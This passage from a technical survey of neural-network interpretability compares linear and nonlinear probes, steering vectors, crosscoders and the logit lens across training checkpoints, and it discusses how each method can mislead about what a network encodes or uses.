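Here *W* and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. Suppose an activation has ten independent entries with equal variance, and one of them is *z*. A linear probe decodes *z* perfectly, but *z* explains only 10% of the activation's variance.

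In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly from wide networks, even those with random weights. Probe accuracy didn't reveal the differences in reverse predictivity, which was about 0.2 for random weights, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues add two more diagnostics. *Spectral concentration* measures how far the leading principal components are linear functions of the properties, and a transfer test applies a probe fitted under one condition to a different condition. They tried all three on DINOv3 with drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for random weights. When they applied a probe fitted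 on one style to the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for networks with random weights.

A network can encode a property and still have a low reverse score. A general-purpose image network has to encode much more than positions, and positions were easier to decode from larger DINOv3 networks even though they accounted for less of those networks' variance. A low score would be normal for a small part such as a hubcap. The diagnostics can show that a representation doesn't consist mainly of the chosen properties, but high scores don't prove that it does.

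Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They describe language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe could still identify each day, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. They also cite an earlier study of Llama 2 7B's last layer that found a shared direction from countries to their capitals, but none from parts to wholes. This result concerns only a single direction shared across word pairs, so part-whole structure could still be decodable.

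### Linear and nonlinear probes during training

*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) comes closest to providing a timeline that compares the two kinds of probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained image networks on data with some labels replaced at random. Such networks eventually memorise the wrong labels, and their accuracy on new images falls. Yet probes on their hidden layers often classify new images better than the networks do, which the paper calls *latent generalisation*.

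Their quadratic probe finds a set of perpendicular directions **p**₁, **p**₂, … for each class, which together account for 99% of the variation in that class's training activations. Their linear probe uses one direction **v** per class. The scores for an activation *h* are

$$s_{\text{quadratic}} = \sum_k (h\cdot \mathbf p_k)^2, \qquad s_{\text{linear}} = h\cdot \mathbf v.$$

Early in training, the quadratic probe's accuracy usually rose with the network's accuracy. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less. The linear probe often did even better. Copying the linear probe's directions into the network's output weights improved many of the networks without further training.

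Neither probe was consistently better. The quadratic probe was clearly better in the early layers of ResNet-18, but the linear probe was better in its later layers late in training when many labels were wrong. The linear probe's lead there is weak evidence that information became linear. A general quadratic probe includes every linear probe as a special case, so a linear probe can do better only if the quadratic one is restricted or poorly fitted.

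The fitting method mattered even between linear probes. Logistic regression usually did worse than the linear probe above when many labels were wrong, perhaps because it fits the wrong labels more closely. With many wrong labels, the quadratic probe on the early layers of a randomly initialized ResNet-18 beat the best accuracy the network itself ever reached. A nonlinear probe's early success can therefore come from the input and the architecture.

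None of the studies discussed so far shows a whole that was decodable only by a nonlinear probe early in training and by a linear probe later. The Othello studies compared trained networks with random ones and did not probe the checkpoints in between. The table shows how to interpret the possible patterns, assuming the untrained network is below the threshold and both probes have the same labels and enough data.

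| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear first, linear later | Training made the whole easier to read between the two onsets | Whether the network encoded the whole at the earlier onset or the probe assembled it from parts |
| Both at the same checkpoint | A weighted sum can read the whole from then on | Whether the network combined the parts, since a linear probe can assemble some wholes itself |
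| Nonlinear only | The activations contain enough information to compute the whole | Whether the network computes it, perhaps in a form that other labels would reveal |
| Neither | These probes cannot read the whole from this layer with these labels | Whether it is decodable at another layer or token, or with a stronger probe |

When the nonlinear probe comes first, its curve may simply follow the parts. Suppose the whole is "both slots hold the same part", each slot has two equally likely parts, and a probe decodes each slot with accuracy *p* and independent errors. If a nonlinear probe just compares the two answers, it is correct when both are right or both are wrong:

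$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This gives 82% when *p* is 90%, and it passes an 85% threshold when *p* reaches about 92%. The whole would then become decodable shortly after the parts, even if the network never compared the slots. Researchers can check for this by fitting a second nonlinear probe to the decoded parts alone. If it matches the probe on the full activations at every checkpoint, the nonlinear curve is no evidence that the network encodes the whole.

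## Does the network use what a probe can decode?

A probe's success shows that a property is *readable* from the activations. The claim that the network *uses* the property is stronger, because it means the network's output would change if the activations no longer carried the property. The claim that the network uses the property for a particular purpose is stronger still.

Suppose a network describes a photograph as "a car with silver wheels beside a bicycle", and a probe can decode which vehicle the wheels belong to. A researcher can test whether the network uses this information by erasing it and checking whether the description changes. But the description might change only because the edit damaged the activation. To test whether the information serves a particular purpose, the researcher edits the activation so that the probe decodes the wheels as the bicycle's, and predicts beforehand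 that the description will become "a car beside a bicycle with silver wheels". The Othello edits passed this second kind of test, because the network's moves changed to fit the edited board. On the masked boards, composites stayed decodable in late layers where editing them had little or no effect on the output.

A probe's accuracy can also differ from the network's without any edit. He et al. compared sentences like "the author that the guards like" and "the author that likes the guards". By the end of training, probes for the subject's grammatical number had reached their maximum accuracy on both, yet the network chose the right verb more reliably after the first kind. Such a gap means less on number-comparison tasks, because probes were already 86 to 89% accurate before training. They had probably learned a value for each number from its token.

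### Program state in a network trained on programs

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a transformer that writes programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training text shows five pairs of grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 instructions that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The texts never show the intermediate grids. In the test, the network must write a program that fits five new pairs.

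The robot's state depends on the whole sequence of instructions so far. Jin and Rinard ran the network's programs and fitted probes for the state after each instruction: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle is ahead. They call the geometric mean of the three accuracies *semantic content* and measured it about every 5% of training.

They describe three phases:

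- **Babbling (the first half of training).** The programs were repetitive, and about 10% were correct. At one point the network answered every test with nine "pick up" instructions.
- **Syntax acquisition (50 to 75%).** The programs became much more varied, but only about 25% were correct by the end of this phase.
- **Semantics acquisition (the last quarter).** The share of correct programs rose to 92.4%.

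Semantic content was erratic during babbling, when a probe only had to learn what a few repetitive programs do. It was lowest in the middle phase and then rose along with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a linear fit between the two explains 82 to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe. This is limited evidence of a link, since any two curves that climb steadily over the same ten or so checkpoints will correlate strongly.

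The network might also store only a list of the instructions, and the probe might compute the robot's state from it. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations, ran the same programs with new meanings for the instructions, and fitted new probes to the resulting states. One version swaps left and right. The other reassigns all five instructions, so that "turn right" means "move" and "move" means "turn left". Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". It ends one square to the east under the original meanings and one square to the west under the swap. Under the full reassignment, it moves one square north and then turns to face west.

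If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The table shows semantic content at the end of training as a percentage.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

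The larger drop, in the last column, is the weaker evidence. Only two of the five instructions originally turn the robot, but four do after the reassignment, so the robot's direction is harder to work out even from a perfect list. The swap is a fairer comparison, and it produces a drop of 1.7 to 5.9 points. This probably understates the network's contribution, because a probe can often get the swapped state by mirroring the original one. The advantage of the original meanings was absent during babbling and grew as the programs improved, which also suggests it comes from the network. However, the prompt includes the grids after the program has run, so some of the advantage could come from the robot's final position.

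The probes also predicted future states, but this is weak evidence that the network plans ahead. The strongest probe scored 77.3% two instructions ahead, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumes the current state doesn't change. It scored 79.2% one instruction ahead, below the baseline's 83.9%.

None of these tests changes the network's activations. They address whether the semantics come from the network or the probe, but not whether the network uses the state to choose its next instruction.

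### When does adding a direction begin to work?

Testing whether a network uses what a probe can decode requires changing the network's activations. The simplest way is *steering*, which adds α*v* to an activation *h*, where *v* is a direction associated with a concept and α sets the strength. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, steered successive checkpoints of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They first trained each checkpoint briefly on dialogues, because the unmodified checkpoints rarely gave sensible replies.

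The direction for anger came from pairs of short scenes, one involving anger and the other a different emotion. It was the first principal component of the differences between their last-token activations. The inner product of this direction with new activations measured how well it captured the concept. ChatGPT rated the anger in the steered replies.

Before 48% of training, the anger direction looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, it matched the activations well in the upper layers, and steering began to work at about the same point. The network could express anger in reply to a prompt before steering worked. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded weakly even at the end of training.

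The researchers also derived directions from correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows the stage at which the match between direction and activations jumped most sharply from one layer to the next, and the stage at which steering began to improve accuracy.

| Question set | Sharpest jump (% of training) | Steering helps from (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA (science facts) | 63 | 65 |
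| RACE (reading comprehension) | 93 | 90 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 99 | 99 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 100 | 98 |

The two dates are never more than three points apart, and steering comes first in two of the four rows. So in these data, separation and steerability appear at about the same time for each concept, though that time varies widely between concepts. The data don't show when the concepts became decodable, because a principal component captures whatever varies most and can look like noise at a checkpoint where a probe fitted to labels would succeed.

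In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fit probes on six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints. From step 1,000 on, the probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The AUROC of the largest network's own answer scores started near chance and reached 0.91 only at the final checkpoint. Xun then steered along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, this had no more effect than steering in random directions. In the other five, it made answers worse in four early cases and better in one. Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions.

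The test provides only weak evidence for the apparent long delay between when a probe can decode the information and when the network uses it. The edits were small, and in the three largest networks even the biggest effect was no larger than the typical effect of a random direction. The checkpoints also start at step 1,000, so the probes may have relied on something in the prompts that was decodable before training.

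Larger edits gave different results. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested binding in text. Each prompt lists six pairs, such as "lock: balance", and later asks for the partner of one word. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, they used the probe's weights to push the activation towards a different answer, either the correct one or the one the probe had decoded. The push was half the length of the activation. The table shows the share of errors that each edit repaired.

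| Training step | Correct answer as target (%) | Probe's answer as target (%) | Random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |

Most errors were repairable by step 8,000 when the edit aimed at the correct answer. Here the directions worked before the probe could reliably identify which one to use, so a study that used only the probe's answers would wrongly suggest that the network became steerable late in training. In Pythia-6.9B, steering towards the correct answer improved more gradually, from 13% to 46% to 87%.

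Ravulapalli and Chadha stress that a successful repair doesn't show that the unedited network uses the same direction. They also warn against assuming that, when a probe is right and the network is wrong, the network has discarded the information. Suppose the score for answer A is always 0, and the score for answer B is −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The network always answers A, but a probe could still decode the correct answer from B's score.

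### Tracking features without labels

Probes and steering both require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A *crosscoder* instead learns a dictionary of features from the activations of several checkpoints at once, without labels. If *x_c* is the activation of checkpoint *c* for some token, the crosscoder computes one shared list of feature values *f* and uses it to reconstruct every checkpoint's activation:

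$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_c.$$

Training reduces reconstruction error and penalises active features, so only a few are active for any token. Each checkpoint has its own decoding matrix, so a feature can contribute a lot at one checkpoint and nothing at another.

*Crosscoding Through Time* trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three language models, usually on three checkpoints at a time. To measure when a feature matters, it uses sentence openings that need a singular or plural verb. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is how much the log-probability of the wrong verb, minus that of the right one, rises when the feature is set to zero. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

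$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

If removing a feature has effects of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 at three checkpoints, the checkpoints' shares of the total effect are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These shares don't measure how large the effects are, so the study selects features with large effects before comparing the features. It also estimates the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature, and these estimates don't guarantee that a feature is causally important.

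In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then levelled off. The features that mattered kept changing. After 1 billion tokens, they included detectors for the word "woman" and for fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion, detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for individual languages gradually gave way to shared ones, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

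This is a move from single tokens to abstract groups, not quite from parts to wholes. "Plural nouns for people" is a taxonomic category of words rather than a whole made up of them. Detectors for compound nouns and multi-word names come closer to detecting wholes, and they too mattered mainly at the later checkpoints, but so did the preposition detector, which responds to single words.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also applied crosscoders to training checkpoints. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex patterns emerged later. The paper relates this to a two-stage account of transformer training, with a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. It used attribution to connect the features' development to performance on other tasks.

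Probes give an earlier and more compressed timeline. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so 1 billion tokens correspond to about step 500 and 4 billion to step 2,000. In a larger Pythia, the probe for a subject's grammatical number was already almost perfect by step 512, so it could not have shown the later replacement of features.

A probe reads one checkpoint at a time, whereas a crosscoder computes a feature's value from all the checkpoints together, so a late checkpoint can supply information that an early one lacks. A feature's presence in the crosscoder's shared dictionary therefore doesn't show when it emerged, and even a large effect at an early checkpoint doesn't prove that a probe could have read the feature there.

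### Steering without decoding

Steering can also work when the usual readouts fail. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six language models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The steering direction was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf looked for the answer inside the unsteered network using the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final matrix to an earlier layer's activation as if that layer were the last. The lens succeeded on a prompt if the answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

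In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens found the answer less than 10% of the time at every layer. On the capitals task, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 88% accuracy with steering, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

A probe with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in one Gemma model, the probe scored 91.2%, compared with 8.1% for the lens and 34.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly found that a nonlinear probe detected one concept 18 layers before a linear readout did.

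The remaining five cases can be partly explained. Three concern the colours of objects, where ten guesses cover most of the possible answers. In one Mistral model, the probe with shuffled labels scored about 98%, so even a perfect probe could not have beaten it by the five points Nadaf required.

The size of the gap also depends on how Nadaf scored the answers. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens decodes only the next token. At the last layer, the lens output is the network's own next-token prediction, so it would have shown the capital whenever the steered Llama model produced it immediately. Even after steering, the lens output showed the capital at most 7.8% of the time, so most of the correct answers probably came after some other token.

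Nadaf's explanation of what the directions encode is more convincing. Passing them through the final matrix produced unrelated word fragments, even for directions that gave more than 90% accuracy. The directions seem to work as instructions, such as "name the capital", rather than as answers, so a probe for the answer would miss them.

### What interventions can get wrong

An edit can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, which Nadaf, citing earlier work, calls a "dormant pathway". Suppose an activation has two entries. Entry *a* is 1 if two parts belong to the same object and 0 if they don't, but later layers don't use it. Entry *b* is always 0, but changing it would strongly affect later layers. The direction *w* = (1, 1)/√2 decodes membership perfectly because *b* never varies.

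Replacing the component of the activation (0, 0) along *w* with that of (1, 0), as in the masked-board edits, gives (½, ½). This changes *b* to ½, so the output changes, and the network appears to use membership when it doesn't. Erasing the component along *w* has the same flaw, since it turns (1, 0) into (½, −½). In unedited activations *b* is never ½ or −½, so these values are one warning sign.

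When steering along an ordinary probe's direction has no effect, the network may still use the concept through a neighbouring direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that probes rely partly on directions that predict a concept but have little effect on later layers. Restricting the probes to more influential directions made steering much more effective, particularly in early and middle layers, and mostly preserved their ability to detect the concept.

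Nadaf's steering almost never reduced a task's average accuracy below the unsteered level, but averages can hide harm to individual inputs. In earlier studies, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on many prompts.

She and her colleagues used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, although activations can grow or shrink during training. A steering push of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only an eighth as long as one of length 80. Steering could therefore start to work at an earlier or later checkpoint even if the network's use of the concept hadn't changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha avoided this problem by scaling each push to the activation's length, but they chose a new layer at each checkpoint, which could also have affected the repair rate.
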